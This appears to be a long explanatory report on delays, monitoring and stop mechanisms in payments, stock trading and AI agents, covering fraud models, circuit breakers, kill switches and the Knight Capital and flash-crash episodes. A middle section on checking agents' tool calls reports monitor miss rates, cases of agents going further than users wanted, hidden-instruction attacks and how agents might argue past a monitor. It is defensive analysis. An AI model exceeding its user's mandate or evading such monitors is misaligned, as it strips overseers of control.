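A bank can also delay changes to a customer's safeguards, such as payment limits, rather than delaying payments. Customers in the euro area can raise their payment limits immediately, even while they are on the phone with a fraudster. In Brazil, customers must wait at least 24 hours for a higher Pix limit, but a reduction takes effect immediately.

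Singapore's banks impose a wait of at least 12 hours after a customer sets up digital banking on a new device or resets important login details, according to a Reserve Bank of India paper that surveyed other countries. The same paper proposed a 24-hour wait before customers could change their trusted person, or before older and disabled customers could leave the scheme.

Delays on changing phones or raising limits probably prevent the most fraud for the least inconvenience of any delays in payments. Few people do either more than once or twice a year, and most can plan a day ahead. A thief who has just stolen a password usually can't wait that long, because its owner may notice. A delay would also suit raising the hard limits on trading systems and AI agents, which somebody under pressure may want to do within minutes.

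### The missing measurements

There seem to be no published figures for how much fraud any of these holds has prevented. The Treasury's impact assessment for the British power was made in advance, so it could only forecast the effects. Losses to scams of this kind rose by 12% in the first half of 2025, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, but they might have risen further without the power. The power also started 23 days after the refund rule, so national totals can't show the effect of either one alone.

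The harm to honest customers is equally unclear. Neither Britain nor Singapore appears to publish how many legitimate payments banks hold, how long customers wait or how many miss a deadline as a result. Banks could easily collect these numbers, since they have to record each hold anyway.

A bank could also measure the benefit of payment holds by taking payments just below its threshold for suspicion, holding a random half of them and comparing the fraud in the two groups. Until somebody does this, the case for holds rests mainly on reasoning about how scams work. Scammers rely on hurrying people, so many victims would plausibly reconsider if they had to wait. It is much less certain that any particular number of hours would be enough.

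### Speed bumps and races between trading firms

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. The delay protects orders whose price follows the market. The SEC approved IEX as a stock exchange in 2016.

Suppose a pension fund has an order at IEX to buy shares at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices elsewhere, currently $10.01. The market falls and the midpoint becomes $9.99. A fast trading firm sees this first and tries to sell to the fund at the old price. While the firm's order is still in the coil, IEX's computer receives the new prices and changes the fund's order to $9.99 without anyone intervening. The fund saves two cents a share.

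A 350-microsecond delay is about 700 times shorter than the quarter of a second a person needs to react to a light. At the average rate at which Knight Capital's fault built up unwanted positions, the delay would have postponed about $900 of them and prevented none.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When news makes a share more valuable, the firm offering it at the old price tries to cancel, while several others try to buy. Even if they all received the news at the same moment, the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Firms that offer shares lose some of these races, so they charge all their customers slightly more to cover the losses.

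Budish and colleagues measured one such race, to profit from price gaps between a fund in New York and futures in Chicago that track the same 500 American shares. The gaps typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed, even though firms had spent heavily on speed.

They propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. The firm with the outdated offer would have until the end of the interval to cancel it. If several other firms wanted the shares, they would have to outbid one another. Under the present system, a firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals could win every race. Under the proposed one, that lead would help only if the news arrived in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.1% of the time.

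Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later tried to measure the cost of these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Public market data show only the winners, so the researchers used the London Stock Exchange's own records of messages over 43 trading days in 2015. These records included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which let them see who lost and by how much.

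For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, they found about one race per minute per share. Races most often lasted five to ten microseconds. They made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest permitted price change. Altogether, the races cost investors roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or £50 on a £1 million trade. Ending them would lower the cost of trading at the available prices by about 17%.

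The study also estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. That figure is much less certain, because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data to exchanges with different rules and firms. Budish had also proposed the remedy before the study estimated its benefits. But the failed messages are direct evidence of the races, and the finding that they are frequent and tiny is convincing.

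Batch auctions would make these races much less important, but they would not give supervisors time to act. A person would barely notice a change in the tenth of a second between auctions, and at Knight's average rate, another $250,000 of positions would build up in each interval. Software could use that time to check a firm's orders as a group, for instance by comparing child orders with their parent order. People would still have to rely on hard limits and on trading halts, which last long enough for them to think.

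### Previews, stages and waits for AI agents

An AI agent's work has more natural places to pause. Much of it passes through software built for people, and some of that software already delays dangerous steps. Customers of Amazon's cloud service, for example, must schedule the deletion of an encryption key 7 to 30 days ahead, because deleting the key makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable.

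A key scheduled for deletion stops working as soon as the wait begins. If an agent schedules the deletion of a key that the payroll program still needs, the program fails the next time it tries to use the key, while an engineer can still cancel the deletion. This is much better than a delay in which the key keeps working until it is deleted. An agent clearing a shared drive could similarly hide folders for a month before they are deleted.

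A preview shows what an action will do before it happens. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computers, first lists what it will create, change and destroy, then waits for a command to go ahead. Suppose an agent tries to rename a database, and the list shows that Terraform will destroy the old database and create an empty one. The request sounded harmless, but a person or an automatic check can catch the word "destroy" in the preview.

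A staged change applies only a small part of the work at first. Amazon's CodeDeploy can send 10% of a program's traffic to a new version and the other 90% five minutes later. Similarly, an agent that has to email 10,000 customers could send 100 messages and wait an hour for complaints before sending the rest. Stages help only if the fault can appear between them. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the orders that triggered the fault didn't arrive until the morning of 1 August.

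Delaying each irreversible step separately can make a job much longer. In the earlier eight-hour run, about 23 of the 2,880 tool calls were irreversible, so waiting 15 minutes before each one would add almost six hours. Saving all 23 for the end would add only 15 minutes and let a person look at them together, but the agent can't always do this, because it may need the reply to an email before it can continue. Delays also work badly for share trades, since the price may have moved by the time the order goes out.

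The designer of a delay must also decide what happens if nobody responds. Gmail sends the message, which is sensible because most messages are fine. India's trusted-person scheme cancels the payment, so in effect it requires approval by a deadline. For an agent's irreversible actions, cancelling is usually safer, although people who get many requests may start approving them all to keep the work moving. For reversible actions, the agent can go ahead and leave a record.

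India has also delayed the launch of a whole system for agent payments. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the operator of UPI had paused its protocol for these payments. The remaining work included protecting users and deciding who is liable when an agent misbehaves.

### Whether delays drive users away

People use instant payments and automated systems because they are fast, and many resent waiting. When Singapore introduced its 24-hour hold, Fintech News Singapore found negative reactions on forums such as Reddit. Regulators defended the hold as a "cognitive break" that interrupts a scammer's pressure. Gan Kim Yong, who chairs the country's financial regulator, said some inconvenience was necessary and advised customers to plan large transfers ahead.

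Competition makes it harder for one firm to introduce a delay alone. The New York Stock Exchange put a 350-microsecond delay on one of its smaller markets in 2017 and removed it two years later. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. A bank that delayed more payments than its rivals might lose customers, including some who were never at risk. Singapore avoided this by getting all its major banks to start delaying payments on the same day.

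A firm can delay a few risky actions and leave the rest alone, as is usually argued, but only if it can tell which ones are risky. The sanctions checks in Europe did this badly, and most of the payments they stopped were innocent. A bank also has to infer a customer's reasons for paying from an amount, an account number and past behaviour.

Choosing what to delay is often easier with AI agents. Software can usually detect a command that permanently deletes data by checking the command and the system that receives it, without guessing anyone's motives. An agent can keep most of its speed if fewer than one call in a hundred needs to wait. The person who gave it the job may be away and not notice the delay.

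## Using software to watch software

Monitoring software can check every order, payment or tool call as fast as the system makes it, even when nobody is watching. It can then block the action or alert a person. It can also miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm about a harmless one, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

### Five seconds on a trading desk

Article 16 of RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time, including orders that clients send under the firm's trading code. Its systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must risk staff who don't report to the trader and can challenge the trader. The firm must also test its out-of-hours contact procedures, so that people with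 enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

Exchanges have a similar duty. The FCA's *General monitoring obligations* requires them to monitor members' orders, individually and in total, and to raise alerts within the same five seconds. An exchange can therefore spot a flood of orders from several firms at once, which no single firm's monitor would show.

At Knight Capital's average rate, a faulty system would make about 7,400 trades and build up $12 million of unwanted positions in the five seconds allowed for the alert. The sudden price moves that Johnson and colleagues counted all ended within 1.5 seconds, so an alert could arrive after they were over.

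When a fault continues, how people respond matters far more than how quickly the alert arrives. If Knight's staff had received an alert after five seconds and disconnected the system five minutes later, the unwanted positions would have reached about $750 million. An alert after one second would have reduced that by only $10 million. At Citigroup, 284 alerts appeared within six seconds and nobody acted on them.

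RTS 6 requires a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary. It sets no time limit for the human response. Involving a person makes sense because an unexpected position isn't always a fault, and withdrawing halfway through a set of trades can add to the firm's risk.

Some alerts are much clearer. If an algorithm has sold ten times as many shares as the customer ordered, the monitor can suspend it immediately and let a person decide whether to restart it. RTS 6 doesn't require automatic suspension for every alert, but a firm gains very little by waiting for a person in such a clear case.

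### How a bank scores a card payment

Fraud models usually act before any person is involved. When someone pays by card, the model scores the payment before the bank authorises it, so the bank can refuse a suspicious one. According to Stripe's *AI for fraud detection*, the company's model uses hundreds of signals, including the card, the device and past purchases, and produces a score within milliseconds.

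*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a European retail bank that has 200 milliseconds to assess each payment, using 87 facts about it. These include the amount, the type of shop, the distance from the customer's home region, whether the device is familiar, and how often and how much the customer has spent over the past hour, day and week.

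The model consists of 250 small decision trees. Each applies up to six yes-or-no tests, such as whether the card has been used for more than four payments in the past hour, and then raises or lowers the score. A £600 purchase abroad, from a new device and 20 minutes after a payment near home, would probably score highly. The bank either blocks a high-scoring payment or sends it to an analyst, depending on the amount and the model's confidence.

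This model catches 83% of fraud, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. The bank handles about 4.2 million payments a day, and roughly 3,360 of them (0.08%) are fraudulent. At those rates, the model would catch about 2,790 frauds a day, miss 570 and flag 1,140 legitimate payments. Mestre and colleagues call the system "representative", so the figures may be illustrative.

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports results for a quite different model:

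| | Fraud caught | Honest payments flagged | Share of flagged payments that were fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in Mestre and colleagues | 83% | about 0.03% | 71% |
| Model in *Topological Fraud Detection* | 28% | 0.17% | 86% |

The topological model flags honest payments about six times as often, yet a larger share of its alerts are correct because 3.4% of the payments in its test were fraudulent, over 40 times the share at Mestre and colleagues' bank. With the same error rates at that bank, it would catch about 940 frauds a day and flag 7,000 honest payments, so only 12% of its alerts would be correct. A firm buying a fraud model should ask how common fraud was in the test.

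Even a very accurate model refuses many honest customers when fraud is rare. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* reports that Stripe's model correctly classifies about 99.9% of legitimate payments, and that about one online payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a million payments, there would be roughly 1,000 frauds, and the model would wrongly flag roughly 1,000 legitimate payments. Even if it caught every fraud, about half the payments it flagged would be legitimate.

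Newer models may do better. In *TREASURE* (2025), Visa's large model trained on payment data outperformed the company's existing detector of abnormal behaviour by 111%. But this gain is relative, so if the existing detector was weak, the new model could still miss most fraud.

People still have to confirm which payments were fraudulent, because models learn from confirmed cases. *Topological Fraud Detection* concludes that how quickly they do this limits what its model can catch. A customer may take weeks to realise that an investment was fake, and until then the payment counts as legitimate in the data.

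### When the shopper is an AI agent

Banks and shops built most of their fraud models to assess human customers. Sadanani, in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, lists signals that Stripe and others have used, such as mouse movements, window size and the battery level of the buyer's device. An AI agent that buys through a direct software connection produces none of these signals.

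Other signals remain, but their meaning changes. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out that many purchases within seconds used to indicate fraud, because no person can shop that fast. Suppose a customer who usually makes three card payments a day asks an agent to organise a party, and it buys from 25 shops in a minute. A model that compares the past hour with the customer's normal spending may well block most of these purchases. Loosening the model for agents would also help a thief who takes control of one.

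Checking identity doesn't solve this. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that an identity check passes even when a dishonest seller has tricked the agent, because the agent using the payment credential is still the one it was given to. The seller might overcharge, bill twice or make several small honest sales before a large dishonest one.

The payment protocol also affects whether a demand for money up front is a warning sign. Paying before delivery is normal under x402, which lets software pay for individual web requests, but a demand for it would be unusual under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, where authorisation comes before the money moves.

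Wrongly refused purchases are also hard to find. As Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* explains, refusing a legitimate payment leaves no disputed charge to study, and the agent may buy elsewhere. A bank could measure the problem by letting through a small random share of the low-value agent payments it would normally refuse and counting how many were legitimate.

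Stripe relies instead on what it knows from other shops about the customer and payment method, and on restricted payment tokens. Sadanani reports fraud rates "near zero" since the company launched its service for agent purchases. This is encouraging, but Stripe sells the service, and criminals may not yet have tried very hard to exploit a new and probably small market. Comparing each purchase with what the user authorised looks like a better long-term test than checking whether the buyer behaves like a person.

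### Checking an AI agent's tool calls

The automatic checks that Anthropic and OpenAI use for their coding agents are themselves language models. Anthropic's works in two steps. A fast filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags a tool call, the model reviews the call again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most calls pass the filter, so few wait for the slower step.

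Anthropic tested this check on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's work. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, while the full check flagged 0.4%. But the full check's extra reasoning also let more harmful calls through. Among 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, the filter missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%. That 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

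In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Developers have published several miss rates for these checks:

| Check | What it had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
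| Anthropic, March 2026 | Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |

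Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's check also refused about 0.9% of requests that users had approved. The table can't show which company's check is better, because the tests differ. Artificial cases can be easier or harder than real ones, and real harmful actions are so rare that developers have few to test on.

One outside test, which Anthropic commissioned, did compare agents with and without their checks. Testers hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. Against Claude models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded with the check off, and none of 720 succeeded with it on. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the check, so the test provides little evidence of how well Anthropic's check works. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% succeeded with the check on, so the check seems to have stopped about two-thirds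 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version.

Some checks run after a tool call. Anthropic scans the web pages and files that a call returns, and warns the agent if they seem to contain hidden instructions. When one agent gives work to another, software reviews the second agent's actions before passing back its results. These checks can keep a bad result from affecting the next step, though they can't restore a deleted file.

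OpenAI also has a model review every code change proposed inside OpenAI. The company accepted a few more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people tend to bypass a slow or noisy check.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Reviewing one day's alerts at two minutes each takes about 336 hours, and only about one alert in 112 is correct.

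| Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 1% | 337 hours |
| 83% | 0.4% | 4,083 | 2% | 136 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 36 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 6 hours |

The third row uses Anthropic's rates from March. Catching more harmful actions hardly changes the workload, while cutting false alarms tenfold removes nearly 90% of it.

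Having too few reviewers also slows responses. If the 10,089 alerts arrive evenly over 24 hours, the company needs 14 people reviewing at all times. With only ten, the queue grows by about 120 alerts an hour, and after eight hours a new alert waits more than three hours. If the monitor only raises alerts and doesn't block actions, a harmful action may continue during that entire wait.

A person doesn't have to see every alert from an AI agent. When Anthropic's check blocks a harmless call, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. An agent's monitor can therefore block more readily than one for payments or trades, where a wrongly refused card payment can leave a customer stranded at a petrol station and a wrongly blocked trade can leave a firm exposed to falling prices. In OpenAI's illustration, three actions in 10,000 led the agent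 to ask a person. At that rate, a million actions would produce 300 questions, or ten hours of review.

The ten harmful actions that the monitor misses are harder to deal with. A reviewer who spent 33 hours reading 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions would have about a 1% chance of finding any of them. It makes more sense to investigate complaints and unexpected losses, and to test the monitor with simulated dangerous actions, just as a firm can test its human reviewers.

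### When the watcher makes the same mistake

Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If they miss the same actions, they will still miss 10%, and the company will have paid for a second check that only gives it false confidence.

Checks built from similar models may well share blind spots. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes OpenAI using the same model to write and review its code. Vaughan (2026) discusses data from nearly 250,000 code changes, in which AI reviewers left fewer comments on code from their own product than on code from others. The reviewers could be overlooking their own kind of mistake, or they could be making fewer trivial complaints.

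Even people can make some of the same mistakes as the software. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were apparently hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

A check is more useful if it works from different information than the agent does. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the record before its check runs, so that the agent can't argue its way to approval. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where an attacker might hide instructions. Adding this material back made the check worse at detecting when an agent had gone too far. But without it, if an agent cancels job 123, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

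A payment system can follow money between banks, whereas a bank can examine its own customers closely but loses track of money that moves on to other banks. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* reports a test of combining the two, run with the Bank of England on 308 million artificial transactions. Banks alone found 44% of the accounts used for money laundering, and the payment system alone found 39%. When banks also used the payment system's findings, they caught 12% more accounts, which would take them to about 49%. The improvement was 26% for types of crime that were new to the models.

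Those gains are useful but modest, and the criminals were artificial too. The larger gain for new crimes is more interesting, because a model trained on old cases is most likely to fail on something new.

Simple rules, such as a cap on deleted files or a comparison of shares sold with shares ordered, are even less likely to share a language model's mistakes. But they catch only the kinds of damage someone thought to count. A company would probably gain more by adding a few such rules to one good model than by adding a second, similar model.

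RTS 6 requires independence between people, but those people may still rely on the same information. A trader and a risk manager can report to different bosses and still use the same faulty price feed. Firms should check whether the failure of one system would leave both without reliable information.

### Supervisors' own AI agents

Financial regulators have far more data than their staff can read. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said the regulator's large data sets came to a billion rows a day. Rathi said the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where they would work alongside human supervisors to deal with market abuse faster.

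The scale makes false alarms a serious problem. If software wrongly flagged just one row in 100,000, supervisors would get 10,000 false alerts a day. An agent might reduce that number by gathering related trades and news before passing a case to a person. The FCA has not published error rates for such a system, and the word "exploring" suggests it may not have one in regular use.

The FCA's workload is growing outside trading too. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the regulator is due to take on anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 businesses, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms it already regulates. The FCA plans to use generative AI to sort the information firms send in. A mistake in this sorting is usually less urgent than a faulty trading algorithm, since a person can reconsider a firm's ranking the following week.

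The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), based at the London School of Economics, argues that reports and inspections are too slow for overseeing banks that use AI. It proposes direct links through which a regulator's AI could test how a bank's AI would respond to a shock. It also wants regulators to track how many firms buy AI from the same few suppliers, because similar systems trained on similar data may all react at the same time.

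Its boldest proposal is for central banks to lend automatically in a crisis, before banks' systems start withdrawing money. Speed would matter because a bank run that once took days might take minutes. But a false alarm could send public money to banks that didn't need it, and banks might take more risks if they could predict when the lending would start. The more immediate proposals, testing banks' systems and tracking their suppliers, would give supervisors useful information without automating the decision to lend.

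## Stopping a system or a whole market

Once monitoring has found a fault, a person or software has to stop the system. Whoever designs the stop must decide what triggers it, what state it leaves the system in and who may restart the system. Lawmakers have mostly thought about the trigger. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains when operation may resume.

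Perez starts with the red stop button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without training or permission. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Stopping an escalator needlessly can also injure people. Stock markets have decades of experience with both stopping too late and stopping when it does harm.

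### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it owned. E-minis are contracts that trade on the Chicago exchange CME, and their value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Shares had already been falling that day, partly because of Greece's debts.

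*Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the SEC, traces the crash to how this order was carried out. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund manager's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would sell 1,800 in the next. Fast traders bought many of these contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

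Buyers then began to leave the market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the E-mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes, and a large fund that tracks the same index fell 6%. By 2:45:28 p.m., waiting orders to buy the fund had dropped to a quarter of their morning level.

Some of the missing buyers had stopped on purpose. Many trading firms had software that paused their trading when prices moved too far, so that staff had time to work out what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, hardly anyone was left to buy. Some shares briefly traded at one cent and others at $100,000, because the only orders left were ones nobody had expected to be used.

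At 2:45:28, CME's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), a paper from the Institute for Financial Markets, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them. CME had built the pause to keep stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, from triggering one another. When trading resumed, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover.

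CME Group credited the pause with helping the recovery and noted that share prices kept falling after the futures had stopped. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 3.9% at 2:42 and lost another 573 points in the next five minutes. The index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest but closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

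CME had an interest in praising its own software, and nobody can know what the market would have done without the pause. But the timing suggests that the pause helped, because the futures had been falling for several minutes and began to recover within seconds of it. The large seller had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while the market was recovering, so the return of buyers seems to have mattered more than the end of the selling.

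The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied disrupting the market. It noted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that its order was only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day. That figure understates its role. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were selling for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts net, and Waddell & Reed accounted for some 44% of them. Another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake sell orders, including on the day of the crash.

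Five seconds is too short for a person to understand what is happening. If the pause helped, it did so by letting buy orders collect before the next trade, much as a batch auction would.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but triggering it took a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not halt trading. In the flash crash that May, the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest point, which came after 2:30, so trading continued. Within two weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. These began in June, and price bands replaced them from 2013.

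A price band stops a share from trading too far from its average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If a share has averaged $50, it can't trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the lowest offer falls to $47.50 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, then restarts it with an auction. Most smaller companies have bands of 10%, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider ones.

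The 15-second wait matters because a single careless order can briefly push a price to the edge of its band. Trading pauses only if no other traders step in at $47.50 during that time.

The market-wide circuit breaker now follows the S&P 500 and has lower thresholds:

| Fall from the previous day's close | Level, if the index closed at 7,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Trading halts for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
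| 13% | 6,090 | Trading halts for another 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The 2010 crash would probably have triggered the 7% halt. That halt has stopped the market on four days, all in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A price threshold works even when nobody has diagnosed the cause. The software that paused the E-mini was designed for stop-loss orders, but it worked the same way when the cause was a large sale and a lack of buyers. Its weakness is that it can also be triggered when prices fall for good reason, such as during a pandemic.

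### Halts that made things worse

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a plunge in China. The S&P 500 was down about 5% at its worst, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide halt, but the price bands on individual securities caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds.

Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares hadn't opened or had been paused, so the firms couldn't tell what a basket was worth. They also risked buying a fund that would be paused before they could sell it. Many held back, and one of the largest S&P 500 funds fell by about a quarter.

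The pauses then slowed the recovery. The trigger had worked as designed, but much of the damage came from how trading restarted. If a fund worth $100 had fallen to $75, its price band was set around the wrong price, so the fund could hit the upper limit and pause again as it recovered. The affected securities averaged 2.7 pauses each, and each pause lasted at least five minutes. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a security after a pause and how they set the next band.

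China's rule for halting its whole stock market lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. On 4 January the index reached the 5% limit soon after 1 p.m. When the market reopened, it took about six minutes to reach the 7% limit. Three days later the market closed after about 14 minutes of actual trading, and the authorities suspended the rule that night.

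The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, in a market that had often moved by 5% the previous summer. Investors who still held shares when trading resumed knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day, so they had good reason to sell at once. In the American system, the threshold that ends trading for the day is 13 percentage points beyond the one that triggers the first halt.

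### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Economists call this rush the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors who fear getting stuck with too much risk sell early. Prices fall lower than they otherwise would, become more volatile near the threshold and are more likely to hit it.

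It is much harder to measure in real markets, because prices often accelerate in a crash with or without a halt. The evidence is mixed:

- In October 1997, American trading stopped for half an hour and then, 24 minutes after reopening, closed for the day. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz later found signs that traders had hurried to act before the second halt.
- On Taiwan's exchange, which limited how far a share could move in a day, a 2003 study by David Cho and colleagues found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit. The evidence for falling prices was weak.
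- After the four halts of March 2020, a group of American exchanges and trading firms found little sign of a magnet effect and recommended keeping the thresholds.

The exchanges and firms were reviewing their own system, but their result is plausible. A 15-minute halt does little harm to most investors, and the index did not fall as far as 13% on any of the four days. The rush to sell before a halt seems to be worst when the next threshold is close and would trigger a long halt, as in China. A regulator can change both the spacing of the thresholds and the length of the halts.

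### A crash with nothing to stop it

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many exchanges around the world, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Over the next day, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass, which counted about 1.6 million affected traders. The exchanges closed more than $7 billion of those positions within a single hour.

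A forced closure, or liquidation, protects the exchange from a customer's losses. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000 and uses it to hold $100,000 of bitcoin futures. A 10% fall would wipe out the $10,000, so the exchange's software sells the position shortly before that point. Those sales push the price down further, which triggers the next customer's liquidation. Bitcoin fell by about 14% from its high that day, and some smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value.

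When liquidations overwhelmed the buyers, some exchanges also closed profitable positions on the other side. This hurt traders who thought they were protected. Suppose a trader owned $100,000 of a coin and had bet an equal amount on its fall. The exchange could close that bet while the price was still falling, leaving the trader exposed to further losses on the coin.

If one exchange had halted trading alone, its customers would have been unable to exit their positions there while prices fell elsewhere, and their debts to the exchange might have outgrown the collateral they had posted. A joint halt would need agreement between competitors in many countries. American bitcoin futures, which do have automatic pauses, closed for the weekend at about the time the fall began.

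A narrower control, which pauses liquidations when an exchange's price for an asset is far from prices elsewhere, looks more promising. USDe, a coin meant to be worth $1, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying much closer to $1 elsewhere. Binance's software valued customers' USDe at the local price and so liquidated some of their positions. A pause would have blocked some of these liquidations without stopping anyone from trading. Binance later paid compensation.

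### What a trading firm's kill switch leaves behind

Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can stop one faulty program without cancelling everything.

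Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already happened. When Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken basket in May 2022, the bank had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. A perfect kill switch used after 45 minutes would still have left Knight Capital with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

A kill switch can add risk. Suppose a firm has bought £10 million of shares and is selling futures to protect itself against a fall. It has sold £4 million of futures when a supervisor cancels all its orders, including those to sell the other £6 million. If the market then falls by 2%, the firm loses £120,000 that the futures would have covered. The supervisor may still be right to stop trading, since a program that malfunctions in one place may be malfunctioning in others, but someone then has to deal with the £6 million of unprotected shares.

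The firm should block new orders before cancelling old ones. Otherwise, some algorithms will replace the cancelled orders with new ones, because their task is to keep trading until the customer's order is filled. After cancelling, the firm has to ask each exchange what traded, since some orders will have been matched while the cancellations were on their way.

Article 14 of RTS 6 covers part of this by requiring a firm to have a policy on using the kill switch, a way to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and alternative arrangements for managing its remaining orders and positions. Knight had no such procedure. Article 17 requires the firm to be able to calculate its exposure in real time, which it needs to do before deciding whether to sell, hold or hedge its remaining positions.

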